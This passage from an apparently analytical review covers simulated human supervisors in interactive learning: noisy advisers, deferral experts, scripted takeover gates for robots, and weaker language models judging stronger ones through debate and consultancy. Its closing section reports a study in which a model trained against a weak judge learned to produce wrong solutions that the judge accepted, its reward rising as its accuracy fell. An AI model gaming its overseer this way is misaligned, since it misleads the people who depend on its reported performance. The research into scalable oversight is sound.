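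The students disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward on nearly 40% of the pairs. When the Mistake script gave wrong answers 40% of the time, RIME failed on a running task, even with ten times as many labels. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it seems people can disagree with the hand-written reward 40% of the time and still be far more useful than a script that flips 40% of its answers. Perhaps they disagree mostly on close pairs, or on things the reward leaves out. Cheng and colleagues say the gap between real human errors and B-Pref's noise needs more study.

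### Advisers with adjustable accuracy, availability and knowledge

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) simulates two kinds of supervisor that advise a learner while it acts. One recommends the next action, and the other approves or disapproves of the last one. Each has an accuracy, the probability that a piece of its advice is right, and an availability, the probability that it gives advice at a given step. The learner has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth between two slopes.

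The "realistic" advisers take their values from an earlier trial with people. Those who recommended actions were right 95% of the time and gave advice at 47% of steps, while those who judged actions were right only 48% of the time and gave advice at 27% of steps. Basing a simulation on measured behaviour is better than choosing a round number. The "pessimistic" advisers have half of each value, and no trial produced those figures.

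Halving both values at once makes it impossible to tell which change did the damage. It also lowers the accuracy of the advisers who judge actions to 24%, but on a yes-or-no verdict the least informative adviser is one who is right half the time. The pessimistic adviser resembles a saboteur more than a careless person, because a learner that reversed its every verdict would be right 76% of the time.

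Bignold and colleagues tested whether a learner should remember advice. One learner used each piece of advice once. The other stored the advice and, when the same situation came up again, followed it 80% of the time at first and less often as training went on. With realistic recommendations, the learner with memory solved the task almost at once and needed about 255 pieces of advice, compared with about 135,000 for the learner without. With pessimistic recommendations, the learner without memory did better, because the learner with memory kept repeating bad advice. A study that used only realistic recommendations would have missed that the better method depends on the adviser.

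In these simulations, advisers with limited knowledge are silent outside the region they know. One gives advice only when the car is on the left slope, and another only when it is near the bottom of the valley. People who know part of a task don't always recognise where their knowledge ends, so confident bad advice from outside it would be a harder test. The adviser for a simulated self-driving car comes closer to that. It knows how to avoid obstacles but ignores speed, so some of its advice is wrong for a car that should also drive fast.

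Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that a learner can use human feedback in several ways, such as treating it as extra reward or using it to guide exploration. They say researchers still need to find out which of these ways is least sensitive to poor feedback.

### Experts who are perfect on half the cases

Learning to defer, the approach behind the chest X-ray system of Sun and colleagues, requires many expert decisions, so researchers often simulate the expert. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use small photographs from ten classes, such as cats and horses. Their synthetic expert is always right on the first k classes and guesses among all ten on the rest.

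They prove that the ideal system passes a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it. This rule depends on how the expert compares with the classifier on each case, not on the expert's average accuracy, so one expert can be much more useful than another with the same average.

Suppose the ten classes are equally common and a classifier is 80% accurate on every class. Expert A is perfect on five classes and guesses on the other five. Expert B is right 55% of the time on every class. Expert A also averages 55%, because she is always right on half the cases and right one time in ten on the other half.

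With A, ideal routing sends the five easy classes to the expert and keeps the rest:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%

With B, the classifier is better on every case, so the system never defers and stays at 80%.

The 90% figure requires the router to identify each case's group before anyone has classified the case. If the router is right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent of those of the classifier and the expert, the system's accuracy is 45% × (1 + q), or 85.5% when q is 0.9. When q is below about 0.78, the system does worse than the classifier alone, because too many cases go to an expert who is guessing.

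An expert like A also makes a deferral method look robust to a drop in the expert's accuracy. If A is perfect on only three classes, A's average accuracy falls from 55% to 37%, yet ideal routing still reaches 86%. With one perfect class, A is right 19% of the time and the system reaches 82%. But an expert who is right 79% of the time on every class would add nothing. The apparent robustness comes from how the researcher chose to distribute the expert's knowledge across classes.

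Mozannar and Sontag also tried an expert closer to real people. They used a dataset in which about fifty crowdworkers had labelled each photograph, and drew one of those labels at random as the expert's answer. This expert was right about 95% of the time, with 91% on cats and 98% on horses, a much smaller gap than the synthetic expert's 100% on strong classes and 10% on weak ones. With deferral, the combined system reached 96.3%, only about one point above the expert alone. Like the composite radiologist of Sun and colleagues, this expert is a pool of many people.

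### Errors that depend on the case

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) criticises the common practice of training a second model to play the expert, often with a few extra pieces of information. If this model uses the same learning algorithm as the classifier and mostly the same data, the two may agree far more than a person and a machine would. A system then gains little by deferring, because the simulated expert tends to fail on the same cases.

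They also criticize synthetic experts that make random errors, either across all cases or according to a single feature, such as the class of a photograph. Human errors are more likely to depend on how difficult a case is, and therefore on many of its details. A method can cope with a one-feature expert without learning anything subtle about who is good at which cases.

Their alternative is a dataset of applications to open a bank account, some of them fraudulent, with decisions by 50 synthetic fraud analysts. Each analyst starts from the true answer and reverses it with a probability that depends on the application:

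P(false alarm) = σ(b₀ − α · s)

P(missed fraud) = σ(b₁ + α · s)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The score s is a weighted sum of the application's features and, for some analysts, a fraud model's rating. A high s means the application looks legitimate to this analyst, who then raises fewer false alarms but misses more fraud. The constants b₀ and b₁ set the basic error rates, and α sets how strongly errors depend on the case.

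The weights differ between analysts. Standard analysts use about twelve features on average, sparse analysts use fewer, and agreeing analysts give heavy weight to the fraud model's rating. Unfair analysts are more likely to reject legitimate applications from older customers. Each analyst can review only a limited number of cases per batch, a constraint that most work on deferral leaves out.

Alves and colleagues used these analysts to compare ways of distributing suspicious applications. The simplest assigns them at random. Another predicts each analyst's errors and looks for the assignment with the lowest cost. In one set-up with standard analysts, random assignment did better, with a cost of 731 against 777. The predictive method did better with sparse analysts, at 737 against 764, and with agreeing analysts, at 784 against 814. Alves and colleagues suggest that these analysts are easier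 to predict because a few features dominate their decisions. If so, a researcher who tests only with simple synthetic experts will tend to favour methods that model the expert, and may choose the wrong method for people whose errors are more complicated.

One limit of the FiFAR analysts is that their realism rests on general findings about human decisions, such as that experts are inconsistent and that a model's advice sways some people more than others. Another is that each feature in the formula pushes an analyst's errors steadily in one direction, which Alves and colleagues warn can exaggerate bias against a group. They recommend using real human decisions wherever these exist.

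They found only two public datasets of real decisions that suited a system with several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled for hate speech by 170 crowdworkers. Each worker judged about 87 tweets, which is very little data for learning what kinds of tweet that worker gets wrong.

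## Scripted supervisors that take over control

A script that takes over from a robot needs more parts than one that compares clips: a gate to start each intervention, a policy to supply the actions, and a rule for handing control back. The policy is usually a neural network already trained on the same task, and researchers can weaken it by stopping that training early. The gate is harder to get right because the only standard for it is when people intervene.

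The methods under test use interventions differently. HG-DAgger, the driving method of Kelly and colleagues, imitates only what the person did while in control. HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues used to teach an arm to insert a RAM card, uses the corrections for reinforcement learning. It adds them to both the initial demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and draws each training batch equally from the two sets.

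*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project with the same lead researcher, trains a robot using the takeovers themselves. The robot's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0, so reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that gives the supervisor no reason to step in. Nobody has to write a reward for the task. The rationale is that people find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash is a bad example to copy, but the car can still learn to avoid whatever made the braking necessary.

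### When the script takes over

The simplest gate is random. In one of the settings that Luo, Dong and colleagues used, the next takeover starts one to ten steps after the last one ends, and lasts one to five steps. This puts the supervisor in control about 30% of the time. Their second gate depends on how good the robot's action is:

P(takeover) = β if Q(s, expert's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

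Q is a reference value function that estimates the reward still to come after an action in situation s. With β at 0.95, the script takes over 95% of the time when the expert's action is better than the robot's by more than δ, and 5% of the time otherwise. A small δ models a supervisor who takes over even when the expert's action is only slightly better. The paper reports that a relative threshold was more effective in practice. For example, if the expert's action is worth 100, a takeover becomes likely once the robot's is worth less than 97.

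One network evaluates the robot's behaviour and another acts, so a script can detect bad behaviour even if it could not do any better itself.

A person couldn't follow this rule literally, because it inspects the robot's next action before the robot takes it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, have the simulated person guess instead:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, human's action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c)

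Φ turns any number into a probability, the expectation is taken over what the person believes the robot might do, and c is the effort of stepping in. In the paper's example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake.

MILE's learning method assumes this formula and its simulated supervisors follow it, so the tests with those supervisors are an inverse crime, as described earlier. Korkmaz and Bıyık also checked the formula with ten people and a real robot arm. It predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover. They admit that the formula accounts only for the present moment, whereas a person may wait for the robot to fail in a way that is easy to fix.

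Other scripted supervisors use simpler rules for taking over. The neural expert in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) steps in when its action differs enough from the robot's, so it may interrupt a robot that has found a different but equally good route. In some tests in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the expert steps in when the predicted path would earn too little reward.

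Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, let the robot decide when to alert its supervisor as it explores, and focus on modelling the correction. They used data from 27 people to train one model of a novice and one of an expert to predict where a person would tell the robot to go next. Both models respond to every alert immediately, but when 20 real people supervised the robot, only 63% of its alerts on average led to an intervention and some progress afterwards.

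### Poor corrections with good timing

Luo, Dong and colleagues tested RLIF with scripted experts of different strengths on three simulated tasks: a robotic hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They express each expert's level as a percentage of a reference expert's performance, and score the trained robots on the same scale. The table gives the strongest and weakest expert on each task.

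| Task and expert level | RLIF, value-based gate | RLIF, random gate | HG-DAgger, action-difference gate | HG-DAgger, random gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |

On Walker and Hopper, RLIF with the value-based gate performs nearly as well with a weak expert, while HG-DAgger, which has a different gate, performs far worse. The difference could therefore come from the gate as well as the method. When both methods have random gates, their averages over all expert levels are almost the same on Pen (35 for RLIF, 38 for HG-DAgger) and on Walker (67 each), and RLIF is clearly ahead only on Hopper (91 to 51). Random gates put RLIF at a disadvantage, though, because it learns from the timing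 of takeovers. A fair comparison would also need results for HG-DAgger with the value-based gate, which are missing.

The weak experts also had excellent judgement about when to intervene, because in the main results on Walker a value function learned from a 110% expert's data made that decision, regardless of the acting expert's skill. When Luo, Dong and colleagues replaced it with one learned from a 10% expert's data, RLIF's score with the 20% expert fell from 103 to 34. Weakening only the acting expert, from 110% to 20%, had lowered the score by 6 points. On this task, RLIF is therefore robust to poor corrections but not to poorly timed interventions.

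Their theory points the same way. If V is the total reward that a policy can expect and V* is the best possible, then

V* − V(learned) ≤ min(V* − V(reference), V* − V(expert)) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the expert or the reference, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The first term depends only on the better of the two policies, so an incompetent expert does no harm if the reference policy behind the judgements is good. However, the proof uses a stricter gate that compares the robot's action with both the expert's and the reference policy's, whereas the gate in the experiments compares it only with the expert's.

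Luo, Dong and colleagues accept that their gate may not represent people fully, so they had an expert user supervise a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance in all 20 test runs. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. These results are good evidence that RLIF can learn from one skilled person's timing, but weak evidence that the person followed anything like the value-based rule, since many other gates could have led to the same success.

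### What people do at the controls

Teegavarapu and colleagues examined the takeovers themselves. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a robot arm as it learned three simulated pick-and-place and assembly tasks with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 time steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

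To grade these steps, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and value function for each task. They first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best available action, roughly as RLIF's gate does. The ratio of the two values was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. However, the robot's progress over the preceding steps was lower before takeovers for every participant and on every task.

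Teegavarapu and colleagues write that people intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress, but participants may have been instructed to do this. If so, the finding partly reflects the instructions. Jiang and colleagues told their 20 participants to supervise naturally and prescribed no strategy, which helps address this concern. These participants said they mainly looked for the robot stopping, slowing down or going back over explored ground. These are all signs of poor progress, though the robot and task were very different, and what people say they look for may differ from what they act on.

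The corrections were poor by the reference policy's standards. Interventions averaged 3.16 on the measure of correction quality introduced earlier, where higher scores are worse, and full demonstrations by people averaged 1.91. Because the tasks reward only success, and later success is worth less, the value of a situation indicates how many steps it is from the goal. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a situation 50 steps away is worth about 0.61 and one 100 steps away about 0.37. An action that takes the robot from the first to the second doubles the time to the goal and scores 2.

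The score of 3.16 is hard to take literally, because it covers a single action and assumes perfect play afterwards. Ten steps from the goal, an action that wastes one step and takes another to undo should score only 1.2. Either many corrections risked a serious setback, such as dropping the object, or the value function gave too low a value to actions that were rare in its training. The second explanation is plausible because Teegavarapu and colleagues report that people often corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it finally learned, such as grasping from the other side. The gap between interventions and demonstrations is more convincing because the same value function scored both, though interventions also tend to start from worse positions.

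The corrections were still useful on the whole. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases. But 30% of interventions left the robot further from the goal than it had been when they began.

Taking over can be even harder on other robots. In *ROVE* (2026), one person watches a humanoid robot and pauses it when failure looks likely. A second person, wearing a VR headset and motion-capture equipment, then matches the robot's pose and takes over. Even skilled operators hesitated at first or pulled the robot's hand back. HG-DAgger copied these movements along with the useful ones, and the resulting policy often hesitated and did worse on both tasks than the robot's initial policy.

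### A gate based on progress

From their data, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a gate that looks back k steps:

P(takeover) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

V is the reference value of a situation, and β here is the probability that the supervisor intervenes when progress is adequate. The parameters are k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377 for all participants and tasks.

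Because the threshold is negative, the probability of intervention rises only when the robot loses ground, although the researchers describe the gate as responding to stalled progress. A robot that stays still for nine steps has made progress of 0, which is above −0.158, so the script treats it like a robot that is doing well. On the scale used above, falling by 0.158 from 0.61 means going from 50 steps away to about 80, which sounds more like dropping the object than getting stuck. The script also intervenes often when nothing is wrong, since β is more than half of α.

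The next table shows how well this gate and two alternatives predicted people's interventions. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of real interventions the gate predicted.

| Gate | Precision | Recall | False alarms per correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 4.7 |
| Quality of the robot's action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 7.8 |
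| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 10.9 |

The progress gate is the best of the three but still predicts interventions poorly. The random gate's precision implies that people intervened at about 8% of the moments tested, while the progress gate predicts an intervention at about 29% of them. Teegavarapu and colleagues report these scores on human data held out from fitting, but they also say that they tuned k and δ on held-out data. If they used the same data for both, the table overstates their gate's performance.

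A gate can be wrong about individual moments and still be a good substitute for people if it intervenes in similar enough situations that the robot learns the same things. Researchers have to train robots with the gate to find out whether the robot does.

### Changing the gate changes the ranking

The human data also motivated Q-OIL, the method Teegavarapu and colleagues propose. RLIF penalises the action before a takeover, whereas Q-OIL gives a small bonus to the actions during one. The bonus encourages the robot to explore where the person took it without requiring it to copy the person exactly. Q-OIL keeps two value estimates, one with the bonus to guide the robot and one without it to judge long-term consequences. With a single estimate, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that caused the takeover, and the robot could learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. The bonus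 has less influence as takeovers become rarer.

Q-OIL and the competing methods were then trained with three scripted supervisors, each using a different gate to decide when to take over: the progress gate, the action-based gate from RLIF, or a random gate. During a takeover, a partly trained policy with a success rate of roughly 50% to 70% supplied the corrections. The length of each takeover was drawn from the durations of real interventions, excluding the longest quarter.

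These runs produced the ranking reversal described earlier, in which HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers and HG-DAgger did better with action-based ones. One possible reason is that action-based takeovers concentrate corrections where the robot is wrong, which helps a method that copies corrections. Random takeovers also cover parts of the task the robot handles well, which may give a reinforcement learner a better sample of successful behaviour. A researcher who used only the random script would rate HIL-SERL higher than one who used only the action-based script, and neither would notice anything wrong with their experiment.

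When four people later supervised some of the same methods, the results were very different from those in the RLIF study. HG-DAgger had some success, but RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. RLIF had earlier outperformed HG-DAgger with a gate designed around RLIF's assumptions. The gate may explain the change, but so may the tasks and the budget, which also differed. HIL-SERL can work with real people when it has enough time.

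Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the methods across the four tiers of correction quality mentioned earlier. These are the success rates of the correcting policies on three tasks, called Lift, Can and Square:

| Tier | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 44% | 58% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| High | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With perfect corrections, most methods reached high success rates, and HG-DAgger was competitive. As the corrections got worse, Q-OIL stayed in first place and its lead grew, peaking in the lowest tier. The researchers say that Q-OIL still depends on intervention quality, but less than the other methods do. By the earlier definitions, this result shows relative robustness and a stable winner, but not absolute robustness.

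The tiers are uneven across tasks. A "medium" supervisor on Can is better than a "high" one on Lift, and averaging over the tasks hides this. A more serious limitation is that every supervisor below the top tier fails like a half-trained robot. None of them hesitates after taking over, as the people operating the humanoid did, or prefers a different grasp because people pick things up that way. Real operators also differ in both the timing of their interventions and the corrections they make, like the skilled and unskilled operators in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025).

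### The perfect match with human rankings

The main argument for the progress gate is that it ranked six methods in exactly the order that real supervision did. The human ranking comes from the 48 runs that the four people already mentioned supervised on Lift and Can. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared final success rates using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. The progress gate scored a perfect 1, and the action-based and random gates agreed less well with people.

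If all orders of six methods were equally likely, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 720 tries. But the coefficient is coarse with so few methods. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.94, and a swap could easily happen at the bottom, where HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn. The six methods are also fairly similar. One is Q-OIL, another is Q-OIL without its imitation term, and a third, BC+RL, is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. A script that favours one of these will probably favour all three.

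Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. The script could produce a gap of 5 points where people produce one of 50, and ρ would still be 1. The size of the gap would matter to anyone deciding whether a new method is worth switching to.

The result supports using the progress gate instead of the other two for a first comparison of methods on tasks like these. The gate matches how the eight participants behaved, though eight is a small number, and it ranked the methods correctly when the alternatives did not. The result is much weaker support for trusting the script on a new robot or with less experienced supervisors, or for trusting the success rates it produces. The two ranking tasks come from the same benchmark as the data behind the gate.

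The researchers who built the script also built Q-OIL, the method that wins under it, which is a common conflict of interest in this field. They could adjust Q-OIL against their own simulated supervisor, whereas RLIF and HIL-SERL came from a different group that had used different supervisors. However, Q-OIL also came first with the four human supervisors, and on a real robot arm it beat its rivals on three tasks with one person supervising. Those results are better evidence for the method than any result obtained with the script.

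They are not independent evidence for the script, though, because Q-OIL and its variants make up much of the ranking the script had to match. A more demanding test would use methods from other groups and record the script's predicted ranking before any human supervises those methods.

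## Weaker language models in place of human judges

People increasingly have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task in question, a problem called scalable oversight. Experiments on it need a supervisor who is clearly weaker than the AI and a way to check the supervisor's verdicts. Many researchers therefore have a weaker language model judge a stronger one on questions with known answers, using the gap between the two models to represent the gap between people and future AI. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses models as "stand-ins for human judges" to save money and time. Its experiments took about five million calls to language models, too many for a panel of people to answer.

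Sometimes the weaker model represents a future AI supervisor rather than a human one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect developers to use an older model to supervise the training of a newer one. Results with a model judge apply directly to that case, and need a further argument only when the conclusion is about people.

### Debate and consultancy

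In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Its proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. In consultancy, one system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

Most studies use consultancy as the baseline and make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues intend this as a worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. It also makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own side, so the same judge is right as often as the consultant. That would be 84% of the time in Kenton and colleagues' text-only tasks without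 a hidden article.

In open consultancy, the judge may go along with the consultant's mistakes. Judges in the study believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The study also included open debate, where one debater picks a side and an opponent has to take the other. Judges caught far more of the first debater's mistakes in this setting, but they also rejected some of its correct answers.

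### What makes the judge weaker

The simplest way to make the judge weaker than the models it judges is to use a smaller or older model. It knows less and reasons less well, so it resembles a person outside their field. But small models also have faults that are hard to match to any human limit. When Carro and colleagues showed debates to Llama-3.1-8B, it picked the right statement 83% of the time when the argument for it came first, and 42% of the time when it came second.

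Another way to put the judge at a disadvantage is to hide a source text from it. The debaters read an article and quote from it, and the judge sees only the quotes. This captures a person's lack of time or access to read everything an AI system has read, but not weaker reasoning. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, every judge did best when given the article, but giving a person the documents won't help if they can't follow them.

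Researchers can also vary how much each side reasons. Debaters usually think in private before they argue, while the judge has to answer immediately, like a person with many cases to get through. When Kenton and colleagues let their judges reason first, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell, perhaps because the judges trusted their own reasoning over the stronger model's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a study that instead limited the stronger model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), because the mathematics problems were otherwise too easy for the model. This cap leaves the model room to improve, but doesn't represent any limit of the human judge.

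Weakening a model judge in these ways does not give it mistaken convictions to overcome. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) acknowledges that a model judge probably replicates human judges poorly on subjects where people's prior beliefs matter.

### People and models on the same questions

Carro and colleagues tested people and language models as judges on the same 100 questions, ten on each of ten scientific topics. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each of the 507 human judges saw one debate or consultancy, while eight language models made more than 75,000 judgements. The human groups in the results total only 493 people. Of these, 80 saw a consultancy, 92 saw only a debate, and 89 saw a debate and then answered a question on a related subject. Another 127 saw a debate and then discussed it with other people, and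 105 did so with two language models.

The main human result comes from the group of 92, of whom 41.3% chose the right statement before the debate and 57.6% did afterwards (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from wrong to right, and four switched from right to wrong. With consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. By a rough calculation from the counts, debate improved accuracy by 19 percentage points more than consultancy did, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 36.

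The group of 92 started with unusually low accuracy compared with the other groups, which began at 50% to 52%, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. Members of the two discussion groups also answered again after the debate but before any discussion, which provides a check. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched to the wrong one. This gain is smaller than the published headline figure, but it is stronger evidence that debate helped.

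The commercial models started much higher. The next table compares them with the group of 92, using counts that follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
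| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy was statistically significant (p = .044, corrected for multiple tests). Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed significance (p = .068, also corrected). Three small open models also lost accuracy, and the loss was significant for Gemma-3-4B, which dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the small models' losses came from debates in which the argument for the right answer came second.

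Carro and colleagues conclude from results like these that debate may not help weaker AI judges the way it helps people. But a judge who starts at 85% accuracy has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Three of the five commercial models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and none was clearly worse than people at keeping right ones. If the 92 people had started at 85.3% and switched at the rates in the table, debate would have lowered their accuracy to about 81%, which is close to what happened to Claude Sonnet 4.

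This calculation is crude, because some of the counts are tiny and the few questions that a well-informed model gets wrong may be unusually hard. Still, much of the contrast between people and models seems to come from where they started. Carro and colleagues say that their models had little room to improve, and that the gap between the commercial models and the debater was narrow. Also, all 190 judgements by Claude Sonnet 4 come from one judge, while each of the 92 human judgements comes from a different person.

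### Beliefs by instruction

The researchers wrote a true or false belief about the general topic into each model's instructions to give the model something to unlearn. This lowered the commercial models' starting accuracy to 50–54%. GPT-4o then improved by 7 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10. Both gains were significant and similar to the gain across all 324 people. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed on average.

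A model assigned a belief can respond to debate differently from a person who holds it. Carro and colleagues instructed each model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that these demands may conflict. GPT-5.2 gained more from debate than any other model when it had no assigned belief, but when it was assigned a false one, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. People who held the false belief improved from 20% to 44%. Perhaps GPT-5.2 used material from the debate to play its part better.

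The models also followed their assigned beliefs more rigidly than people followed their own. Their first answers to the specific questions matched the assigned beliefs 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. A judge this rigid is a poor substitute for a person who holds a belief only vaguely, such as the belief that supersonic airliners never existed.

The claim that debate's benefit spreads to related subjects is weaker still, and the study leaves it open. Of the 89 people in that group, 50.6% answered the first question correctly and 58.4% answered a different one correctly. The final figure did not differ significantly from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). The researchers note that it is close to the 57.6% in the main debate group, but the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better.

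### The same accuracy with different mistakes

A model judge could match people's average accuracy and still be a poor stand-in. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus, judge claims about COVID-19 using debates, then gave the same debates to GPT-4o. People were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, but they agreed on only 67.9% of verdicts. At those accuracies, they would have agreed on 58% if their errors were unrelated.

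Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each participant's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. This raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5%, but agreement in debates stayed about the same, at 66.1%. The researchers see potential in such judges for supervising AI, which is reasonable if the aim is accuracy. But the judges became worse imitations of particular people in one respect, because they now made too few mistakes.

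Debate beat consultancy with people and with every model judge, though the margin was 10 points with people and 19 with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The model judges were therefore enough to show which method was better. That may not hold elsewhere. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate clearly looked better than consultancy when people judged, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6 points after debate and 8 after consultancy, which is close to a tie.

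### When a critic helps a weak model

Results with model judges are similarly mixed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate before judges ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, except with Gemma. Without such an article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest and strongest judges worse. The researchers suspect that training had prepared these models to answer questions rather than to judge arguments, a handicap that people may not share.

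Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report better results with a different set-up in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic accepts or disputes it. Neither has to argue against its own assessment of the solution. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

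They score judges by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If the proposer is right 70% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. This measure suits the task because a judge that approves bad solutions would teach a model to produce more of them.

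The table shows how debate changed macro-F1 and how often the judge had worked through the solution itself when its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
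| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the criticism. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism. Later rounds of argument made no difference. There were only five pairs, and the same two failed both conditions, so the data can't separate the effects of the two conditions.

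These findings are compatible with those of Carro and colleagues because the experiments differ in their tasks, protocols and measures. A judge can test a program on an example or compare a puzzle's rule with its grids, but it can only check a claim about aviation policy against memory. The critic in the later set-up also gives its own assessment, whereas one side in an assigned debate always has to defend a falsehood. Finally, one measure is the improvement in macro-F1 over consultancy, and the other is the change in accuracy between a first answer and a second.

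The condition about checking is a concern when applying these results to people. Tracing a program by hand is slow, and a tired reviewer may well just summarise what the critic said, as the weaker judges did. Elasky and colleagues used no human judges, so their study didn't measure how often people would do this.

### Training against a weak judge

The studies so far all test finished models, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model using the judge's verdicts as the reward. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its real accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near the peak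 for much longer.

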